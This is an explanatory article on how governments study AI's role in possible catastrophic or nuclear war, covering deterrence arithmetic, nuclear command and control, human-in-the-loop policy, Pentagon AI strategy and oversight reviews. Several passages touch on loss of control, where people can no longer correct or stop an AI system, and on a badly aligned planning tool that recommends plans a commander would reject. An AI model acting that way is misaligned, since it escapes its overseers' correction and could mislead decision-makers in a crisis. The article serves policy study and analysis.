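# Government and military studies of how AI could lead to catastrophic war

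## Nuclear stability and the kinds of official study

Governments and armed forces have studied how artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause a catastrophic war. They worry about nuclear war, conventional war that neither side intended, and AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Defence ministries do part of this work, and intelligence agencies, advisory boards, parliamentary committees and hired research institutes do the rest. Much of it uses terms from Cold War nuclear strategy, and much of it appears in documents whose official standing is easy to misjudge.

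### Two countries with missiles

Imagine two hostile countries, Northland and Southland, with 100 nuclear missiles each. Neither attacks, because each believes the other's reply would harm it more than an attack could benefit it. Strategists call this deterrence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72, Nuclear Operations* (2020) sets three conditions for it: a country needs forces that can carry out its threat, the opponent has to believe the threat, and the message has to reach the opponent.

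The threat also depends on missiles that survive the first blow. A country that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability. US planners put survival into a formula, which the Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, gives in a chapter of its public handbook. They call the result "damage expectancy", the chance that a weapon does the intended damage to its target:

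damage expectancy = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences × probability of damage on arrival

An invented example shows how much the survival term matters. Southland has 100 missiles, of which 90 per cent work. Of those, 90 per cent get past Northland's defences, and each one that arrives has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If Southland fires before Northland attacks its forces, survival is 1 and the missiles destroy about 65 targets. If Northland strikes first and destroys nine in ten silos, survival drops to 0.1 and Southland's reply destroys about six.

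A leader in Southland who thinks an attack is coming can therefore do ten times as much damage by firing at once as by waiting. Northland's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to fire even sooner. If Southland's missiles were instead on submarines that Northland could not find, with a survival rate of 0.9 after an attack, Southland would lose little by waiting, since its retaliation would still destroy about 58 targets. The pair would then have more crisis stability, meaning less pressure to strike first during a confrontation.

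Strategic stability is the wider condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Southland, for example, could also have answered its silo problem by building a thousand missiles, and Northland would probably have followed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) uses a definition from the nuclear scholar James Acton, in which a relationship is stable if neither side has, or perceives, an incentive to change its forces out of fear of nuclear use in a crisis. The word "perceives" matters a good deal for AI. Southland's submarines may be safe, but if its admirals come to believe that Northland's software can track the submarines, they will lower their estimate of how many weapons would survive, and the pressure to fire early will return.

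Some officials use the term more broadly, to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states or generally peaceful relations in a region. Not everyone accepts that new technology upsets the balance. The strategist Colin Gray argued in 1980 that rivals can keep a tolerable balance through competition, even when weapons change fast and neither side knows what the other will build. Shanahan answers that nobody yet knows how well AI performs in military use, while leaders in China and the United States make inflated claims about it. He says this reply holds only for the immediate future.

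Early warning changes Southland's sum again. A country whose satellites and radars see the attack coming can fire before the warheads land, so even missiles in silos keep some of their deterrent value. The price is a decision within minutes, on the word of the sensors. The Department of Defense breaks the American process into four steps:

1. Surveillance: sensors on the ground and in space detect and report missile, air and space events.
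2. Correlation: analysts combine the sensor data with intelligence.
3. Warning: crews check the displays against voice calls to the sensor sites, to judge whether the information is valid.
4. Assessment: a senior commander estimates how likely it is that an attack is under way, and the estimate goes to the president over an emergency conference call.

As a safeguard, the system uses two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. One broken or spoofed sensor should not be enough to produce a confident report of attack. The official term for this is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

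Even accurate sensors cannot show what the other side intends by a move. The Air Force warns its planners that an act one commander means as restraint may look like escalation to the opponent. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows more violent through acts whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw.

### The five functions of nuclear command and control

A large organisation stands between a warning and a launch. American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links used to exercise it. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The doctrine divides the work into five functions, which Shanahan defines from Air Force texts. The last column of the table gives a plausible use of AI for each.

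| Function | What it covers | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting which parts will fail and scheduling repairs |
| Planning | Preparing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Matching weapons to targets and redrawing plans when targets move |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Picking missile launches out of satellite and radar data |
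| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons | Summarising the situation and setting out options for the leader |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, to stop, or to disable weapons | Keeping orders moving through damaged networks or, at the extreme, releasing weapons without a person |

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of US nuclear policy, uses different names for the same functions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that the review uses "detection, warning, and attack characterization" for what older texts call situation monitoring, and "presidential decision-making conferencing" for what they call decision-making.

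The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems support these functions. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into these systems or could do so. It is hard to establish how much AI they already contain. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. That seems to conflict with what General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had told the Senate six months earlier. Hays quotes him as looking forward to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", under human authority. Experts whom War on the Rocks interviewed for *When the world's at stake* (2026) said nuclear uses were low on the Pentagon's list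 of AI projects, though they mentioned work on the cybersecurity of NC3.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually concern a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises in time to intervene. The Arms Control Association, in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), traces the first definition to a 2012 Pentagon text about weapons in general. Nuclear-armed states have since adopted the phrase in their pledges to keep people in control of nuclear use.

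The Pentagon's current rules, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), use different labels. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system whose operator can step in and end an attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the website Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

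The match is rough partly because the same machine can change category when its users change their rules. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack, which puts the human in the loop. An inspector could not tell which rule applied by taking the drone apart.

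The idea is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because the "system" includes everything from satellites to launch crews, and a person may be involved at only one point in that chain. If Southland installs software that launches its missiles whenever satellites and radars agree that an attack is under way, that is AI that decides. If the software instead reads the same sensors and shows the president a message, "attack under way, 94 per cent likely", with six minutes left to choose, that is AI that informs. The military term is decision support, which means software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. The president is in the loop, so a pledge of human control over the launch decision holds, but if the figure is wrong, the president has almost no way to find out in the time available.

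People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Shanahan expects the pressure of a crisis to make it worse. He considers automated launch a well-understood danger that states could ban fairly easily. He worries more about AI in intelligence and conventional systems that shapes a leader's picture of events without the leader knowing it. He is also wary of the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's correct output in favour of gut instinct.

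Software meant only to inform an officer can also make decisions. If it discards a doubtful radar return before the officer sees it, it has decided that the return does not matter, and nobody will review that decision.

### How much authority a document carries

Official papers about these dangers differ widely in what they commit a government to. Laws create the strongest commitments, but their strength depends on the wording. In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. This statement of policy is much weaker than a ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 with a draft that would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel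 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft has no legal force unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

The next kind of source is the executive's declared policy. For nuclear matters, the Department of Defense lists its guidance in order: the president's directives, the defence secretary's guidance to implement them, military guidance from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then strategy documents such as the Nuclear Posture Review. Directive 3000.09 applies throughout the Defense Department but not to other agencies. Executive policy also lasts only until someone replaces it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive, but no new text seems to have been published by early December. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's memorandum of October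 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Military doctrine is replaced too. The Air Force's LeMay Center has published a newer edition of the 2020 nuclear doctrine, so the older text is evidence of what the service taught then.

In an intelligence assessment, analysts give their best judgement of what is true or likely, usually about other countries, and leave the response to policymakers. US agencies have judged, for example, that Russia and China are developing weapons that could disable American satellites. The agencies stand behind that judgement, but it doesn't commit the government to any particular action.

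Advisory boards make recommendations that governments can adopt, change or ignore. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by Congress, urged states to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review set out a US policy of keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which covers more than authorisation. The policy is in line with the commission's earlier advice, but the timing does not prove that the advice led to it.

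The report of a parliamentary inquiry gives the views of the committee that held it. Committee members question ministers, military officers and outside experts, publish the evidence and make recommendations. In Britain the government normally replies in writing, and because ministers often reject some of the recommendations, the reply is the better source for government policy.

Commissioned studies carry the least official authority, and readers overrate them most often. Suppose Southland's defence ministry pays an institute to find out whether AI could mislead its early-warning crews. The institute concludes that it could and recommends a ban. The ministry releases the report with a notice that the views are the authors' own, but a newspaper reports that "the government concluded" that AI could start a nuclear war. The newspaper is wrong. Officials chose the question, paid for the study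 and perhaps checked the text for secrets, but no minister had to agree with the report. Another institute under contract to the same ministry might reach the opposite conclusion next year. The newspaper's claim becomes accurate only if the government adopts the finding, for instance in a directive, a budget or a law.

Some works that look official were not even written under a government contract. Hays once advised the Pentagon on space policy, but the Federation of American Scientists published his paper on NC3 with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and its views are his alone. Shanahan had been retired from the military for five years when he wrote his article for a private arms control group. The Congressional Research Service is a government agency, but it works for Congress, and its primers describe policy without setting it.

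A source with little official authority can still provide good evidence. A minister's pledge is the best available source on what a government promises, but a poor one on whether AI would mislead a warning crew. A contractor who has tested warning crews but does not speak for any government may know far more about that.

### Secrecy and the public record

Governments publish their principles much more readily than their test results. The U.S. Air Force says in its 2020 doctrine that most details of nuclear planning are secret. One of its instructions lists the five functions openly, but the Joint Chiefs document it cites for them is marked secret.

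Which documents become public depends partly on who requests them. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines Strategic Command's 2020 instruction on missile warning, which Hayes's institute obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act. John Greenewald, a private researcher, used declassification requests to obtain a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on nuclear operations. A study that found a serious fault in a particular warning system would probably be among the last to be released, because an opponent could use it to choose where to attack. The published record may therefore understate specific technical weaknesses, and outsiders have no good way to measure by how much.

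Some of the secrecy is unintentional. In October 2026, the Pentagon blamed "dysfunction" on its outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. It proposed having AI do part of this work.

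## United States bodies that study these dangers

Several American agencies share the job of studying how AI could help cause a catastrophic war. Most of them began studying AI through an older duty, such as looking after warheads or monitoring foreign militaries.

| Body | Mandate | Method | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Policy for nuclear forces and military AI | Internal reviews, tests, exercises, senior committees | Strategies and directives, some with secret annexes |
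| Strategic Command | Operating US nuclear forces | Regular assessments of weapons and of the command system | Testimony to Congress and little else |
| State Department | Negotiating with other governments on arms and military AI | Diplomacy and commissioned studies | Joint declarations and some of the studies |
| Department of Homeland Security | Protecting the country from attack, including with unconventional weapons | Consulting agencies, companies and scientists | Occasional reports |
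| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Maintaining warheads and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons | Testing AI models with staff cleared to see weapons secrets | General statements, almost no results |
| Intelligence agencies | Judging what other countries can do and intend to do | Analysis of secret and open information | An annual threat assessment |
| Congress | Passing laws and budgets, overseeing the executive | Hearings, letters, requirements in the annual defence act | Laws, hearings, letters |
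| Congressional Research Service | Explaining policy to members of Congress | Reading laws and official documents | Short primers and longer reports |
| Government Accountability Office | Auditing federal programmes for Congress | Audits with access to agency records | Reports, some with secret parts removed |
| Advisory groups and research centres | Answering questions that officials set | Expert panels, modelling, war games | Whatever the sponsor releases |

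The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, but this is a secondary name under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress still uses "Department of Defense" in its laws.

The U.S. Code's *Biennial assessment and report on the delivery platforms for nuclear weapons* requires the commander of Strategic Command and other officials to assess the nuclear command system and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. They judge safety, security, reliability and military effectiveness in every even-numbered year, and report to the defence secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials. The latest reports were due on 1 December 2026. Any problems caused by AI in the command system should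 appear in these reports. But each official assesses the systems he or she is responsible for, so a separate review would also be useful.

The government gets some second opinions from federally funded research and development centres, which are private organisations that work for it under long-term contracts. RAND and CNA run such centres. CNA studied AI in nuclear operations for the State Department, which also paid the company Gladstone AI for a report on catastrophic AI risks. RAND has assessed global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, advises the government on technical questions that are often secret.

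The Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture, an advisory panel, warned of a world in which the United States faces two nuclear rivals of similar strength. Congress then required annual briefings on what the Defense and Energy departments had done about the panel's recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* reports that the negotiated text of the fiscal 2026 defence act would have withheld some Pentagon money until the first briefing took place.

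### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out the Pentagon's plan to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and told senior leaders to treat moving slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what its makers and users want. A badly aligned planning tool might learn to recommend whatever scores well in simulation, including plans that a commander would reject if he saw how they worked. Hegseth did not define the word and may have been thinking partly of offices that had yet to agree with one another, but the technical meaning is more natural in a memorandum about AI. On that reading, he accepted that some systems would enter service before anyone could make them behave reliably.

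There is a serious case for his ranking. A country that fields AI years after its rival may lose the ability to deter that rival, and this weakness can also lead to war. Delay also leaves soldiers with worse tools. But the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, and it applies one ranking to very different uses. Somebody can correct an error in a program that processes travel claims a week later, but if software misreads an opponent's missile movements in a crisis, the error could lead to catastrophic war before anyone can correct it. The language of racing also conflicts with the goal of strategic stability, which an arms race undermines.

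Hegseth backed the ranking with a goal of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law, and his list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not forbid particular military applications. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

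Two of the strategy's seven lead projects relate to the danger of unintended war. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battle management and decision support. It covers work from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The public text gives no further explanation. If this means continuously adjusting pressure on an opponent and using software to interpret the response, much would depend on whether the software interprets it correctly.

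The department measures these projects by how quickly it deploys systems, how much people use them and how the systems affect missions. None of the measures Hegseth asked for counts errors or accidents.

The public memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it has a classified annex. The Barrier Removal Board cannot set aside an act of Congress, so it cannot waive the statutory policy on "positive human actions" in nuclear orders. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons has less protection because it is departmental policy, but Congress requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of it, with reasons, within 30 days.

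That requirement comes from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence act, which contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many speed up adoption, but several require the Pentagon to check the systems it adopts. One orders a security policy for all military AI that covers threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. Another creates a team to write a common method for assessing AI models.

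Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that this team may work slowly. Its method is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. By then a department that follows Hegseth's 30-day rule will have replaced its models many times. The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this leaves out powerful systems with few users. An AI tool for a missile-warning crew could easily be left out, even though its errors could matter more than those of almost any other system.

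### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the same act deals with AI that does not exist yet. It began as a bill that Senator Mike Rounds (2025) introduced in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final version, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), renames the committee but still focuses its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The section does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, a news report on the bill, uses a definition from IBM.

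The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee together. The other named members are:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget
- the department's chief digital and AI officer.

The defence secretary can add representatives of the military departments, innovation centres and other parts of the Pentagon.

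The law does not guarantee a seat to Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, who is leading the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy, or to the commander of Strategic Command. Both would matter for nuclear questions, and Hegseth could bring in either of them or their staff.

Congress gave the committee six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any now in existence, including systems that approach or reach AGI.
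2. Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's leading models and AI agents to new chip designs and computers modelled on the brain.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Analyse what happens to military networks, and to the commanders who rely on them, when advanced AI becomes part of them.
5. Draw up a strategy for adopting advanced AI with ethical, policy and technical limits, including an assessment of whether people can override it.
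6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences.

The fifth task comes closest to addressing loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. It calls for limits that preserve "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". None of the tasks mentions nuclear weapons, early warning or escalation. The committee could consider these under the fourth task, since nuclear command relies on military networks, but it could also satisfy the law without discussing nuclear war.

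The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027. Until then it must meet at least once every three months, which Basumallik and colleagues estimate could mean only three or four meetings before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its members, who already run large organisations, will hand the work to subordinates, who would write something acceptable to Congress and put off the hard disagreements. But they also note that the Pentagon has used such committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems. A deputy secretary who cared about the subject could do much more than the law requires.

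It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. The law required Hegseth to establish it by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that the committee had met. This is weak evidence of neglect because the Pentagon does not have to announce either step, and the report in January will be a better test.

At least one senator, Jim Banks, has tried to shape that report. In a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee, nearly all of them about China. He asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly and whether that would give one country a lasting lead, whether the United States could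 detect an advanced system in a secret Chinese data centre, and how China might sabotage American AI development.

Banks framed these questions around competition, but they also bear on war. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a permanent lead has a reason to act before that happens, much as Southland had a reason to fire before its silos were hit. Good detection methods could calm such fears or confirm them. Banks asked how Chinese officials think about AI's opportunities and risks, but not how they see American efforts.

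In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a more substantial effort than the steering committee. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan 2026) would have the Pentagon set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to run war games on sudden AI crises and write plans for responding to them, including how to work with AI companies and the owners of large computing centres. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate-level training or similar experience in AI or a related field. The amendment defines AGI by its ability to match human experts in areas that include nuclear weapons, cyber attack and self-improvement. It will have no legal force unless the House adopts it and it survives negotiations with the Senate.

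### The 2026 threat assessment

American intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment that covers all the main threats to the country. A law requires the assessment, which looks mainly at the coming year. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) covers AI in about a page. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the agencies, prepared it from information available up to 14 March.

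The analysts call AI a defining technology of the century. They consider China the most capable competitor and say it aims to overtake the United States by 2030. They report that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. AI could also help design weapons, assist cyber attacks and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The analysts write that these uses carry risks, so the systems need careful engineering before militaries deploy them widely, and people must keep control of the machines.

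Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went somewhat further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In her prepared statement, she spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026). Neither she nor the analysts explained how that might happen.

*US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) compares the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment with the 2024 and 2025 editions and finds that AI takes up more of it. The 2024 edition raised the possibility that AI could help create new chemical weapons, and discussed propaganda and surveillance at length. The 2026 edition barely mentioned disinformation and added targeting. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) notes that this edition was the first with a separate section on technology, but expects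 it to have limited influence because the administration was cutting research that the analysts considered vital.

The AI passage is longer but still not very precise. Elsewhere in the assessment, analysts use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how sure they are, and they give numbers. For example, they expect the number of missiles that could threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The AI passage has no such estimates, which makes it closer to a statement of principle than to a forecast that events could prove wrong.

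The section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons does not mention AI, which is odd because the analysts apply the logic of crisis stability to other technologies. They judge that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, because it could make Washington more willing to start military action in a crisis. They also write that better American satellites will probably push rivals towards new weapons and more aggressive strategies. The same reasoning would apply to AI that made China's mobile missiles easier to find, but the analysts do not say so publicly.

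The assessment may omit the subject because a secret version covers it, and the foreword offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. Another possible reason is that the assessment concerns threats from abroad over roughly a year, so whether American software could mislead an American president is outside its scope. The Pentagon is responsible for that question, and its most thorough reviews of its nuclear systems are secret.

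### The fail-safe review

In nuclear policy, "fail-safe" refers to safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. They include locks on warheads, rules for confirming an order and changes to how a president decides. In 1992, an independent committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the American safeguards for Defence Secretary Dick Cheney. Its report remains the best guide to how such a review works, though much of it is still classified.

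NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how Kirkpatrick's committee worked. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a private organisation that campaigns to reduce nuclear risks. The committee had three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, and drew on five study groups on subjects such as weapon systems and the command network. To keep the work independent, it took briefings from experts outside government, used "red teams" to attack its conclusions, and recorded dissent.

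The committee had to balance preventing anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority against ensuring that a genuine order gets through quickly, even during an attack. Stricter locks help prevent unauthorized launches but can interfere with genuine orders. The committee looked at coded locks for weapons at sea and at devices that would destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. A destruct device would make some mistaken launches reversible, but an enemy who obtained the code could use it to destroy the country's missiles in flight.

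Outsiders can use public documents to trace some of what became of the secret review's ideas. NTI found plans for coded controls on missile submarines in the Pentagon's public documents of 1994 and 1995, and the controls were completed in 1996 or 1997, according to later sources. It found almost nothing about the destruct devices. Four of the committee's other proposals also appeared in a Pentagon paper of November 1991, but the committee was still at work then, so either could have influenced the other. A paragraph on reducing risks with China remains entirely secret more than three decades later.

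In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required the defence secretary to arrange a new independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, conducted in a similar way to Kirkpatrick's (Andreasen, 2024, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that the new review would cover weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. Andreasen, a former White House arms control official, expected results in the autumn of 2024.

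NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* says that the review finished that year and that Congress was briefed. NTI's downloadable documents include the 1992 report and the 2022 law, but no report from the new review. NTI lobbied for the review, so it is well placed to know about it but also has an interest in presenting it as important. The public record does not show what the reviewers recommended, how far they looked at AI, or whether the Pentagon adopted any of their recommendations.

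The review's mandate was wide enough to include AI. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet about the review's aims, lists mistaken use after a false warning as one danger and gives cyber threats as the main example of a new one. But the 2024 review ended before Hegseth's strategy and before most of the AI systems now in military use, so it could not have tested them.

In September 2026 NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for another round of fail-safe reviews, focused on AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system mostly behaves as its designers intended, that people make the important judgements and that engineers can test a technology properly before they rely on it. AI weakens each assumption. A model's behaviour can change with an update, and a commander's judgement may rest on a software-generated summary. Few people in either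 advanced AI development or nuclear operations also understand the other field.

Shanahan worries more about the intelligence tools outside the nuclear launch system than about the software inside it. Commercial AI may struggle to pass the very strict rules for new software in the launch system, but those rules are less reassuring about the tools outside it.

### The Inspector General's audit and the nuclear strategy review

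The Pentagon's Inspector General, an internal watchdog with some independence from the defence secretary, checks nuclear systems more narrowly. Its 2026 audit of cybersecurity in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) concerns protection against intruders. This matters for AI because an intruder in a warning network could feed false data to the software that interprets it. A security audit would not necessarily reveal whether the software misleads its users when nobody is attacking it.

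Little of the detail is likely to become public. An evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2024), which dealt partly with Air Force guidance on the independent checking of nuclear weapons software, gives an idea of what to expect. Its project number dates from 2022, so the work took roughly two years. The public version omits secret passages but includes a table of recommendations and shows which ones officials had yet to resolve, which is more than the public has from the 2024 fail-safe review. The Inspector General keeps a recommendation open until it has checked that the service made the change.

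The Pentagon is also rethinking what its nuclear weapons are for. It chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" under Colby instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, which recent administrations have published at least in part. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) summarises an NBC News report from August on the review's direction. Colby reportedly wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", the plan to destroy as many of an opponent's nuclear weapons as possible in a massive strike. He also wants more options for threatening or using smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war.

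The two changes could have opposite effects on crisis stability. An opponent that expects no massive strike on its missiles has less reason to fire them early. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, said he would welcome that change. But he called a new reliance on tactical weapons dangerous, because nobody can guarantee that a nuclear war will stay small once it begins.

AI could affect both parts of the plan, for instance by helping to find missiles or speeding up decisions in a regional war. The reported debate has been about targets and weapons, and does not indicate whether the new strategy will keep the 2022 commitment to a human in the loop. Because that commitment was in a Nuclear Posture Review, the government could change it in a different kind of document without saying so publicly. Losing a published review could matter as much to outsiders as any change in the strategy.

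### Testing AI models for nuclear-weapons knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, studies whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If more states or groups had nuclear weapons, a war could begin in more places, though this path to war is less direct than a false warning of attack. A bomb-maker would also need more than knowledge, because a weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

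The agency's staff know which answers are dangerous, an advantage that AI companies lack. Much information about weapon design is secret by law, so a company cannot legally write a full test, and a published test would show readers what to look for. NNSA began testing models from the American company Anthropic in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a filter to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as homework about reactors. The filter sorted about 96 per cent of conversations correctly in early tests, which used artificial prompts. NNSA's own findings about what the models know remain secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* explains that Congress oversees the agency and has an independent board to advise on safety at its sites. The board deals with nuclear facilities, so tests of AI models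 fall outside its usual work.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate the testing of AI models for national security risks. The government's AI Safety Institute led the task force, which included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and a month later gave it the lead in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, including nuclear risks. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had ordered the Energy Department to develop tests of AI models for nuclear risks. That memorandum has since been rescinded, but the testing may well continue because it also depends on agreements with companies.

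In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction reported to President Biden on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. After consulting other agencies, AI companies and researchers, the office concluded that AI could make such attacks easier to carry out over time. It was especially concerned about gaps in the rules for chemical and biological research, and it recommended shared guidelines and closer contact between government and AI developers. Biden had called for the report in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed breaking up the office that wrote the report.

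## Bodies in Britain, France, China, Russia and other states

Outside the United States, Britain has published the most detailed work on how military AI could lead to war, but hardly any of it is government policy. The defence ministry's futures centre, the government's science office and a contracted research institute wrote the main papers, and each carries a notice that its findings do not represent the government's views.

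### The British defence ministry's look ahead to 2055

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), the seventh edition of a series that began in 2003, looks ahead to 2055. It was written at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's in-house think tank. The centre has since become Defence Futures and Force Design, according to the ministry's *Defence Futures*.

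For this edition, the centre's staff wrote more than 60 research papers, held in-person or virtual visits with 40 countries and consulted over 10,000 people. The team included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. It identified 22 trends, such as growing dependence on AI and sharper competition between states for a technological edge, then used cross-impact analysis to judge how strongly each trend would influence the others. The team acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, and the centre starts from the premise that nobody can predict the future.

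The UK Ministry of Defence considers a full-scale war with worldwide effects plausible. It expects rising defence budgets and investment in new technology to increase the risk of miscalculation, and it warns that more countries may acquire nuclear weapons. In the thematic chapters of its short summary, the ministry worries that regulation will lag behind AI, but it discusses AI and nuclear weapons separately and does not explain how one might affect the other.

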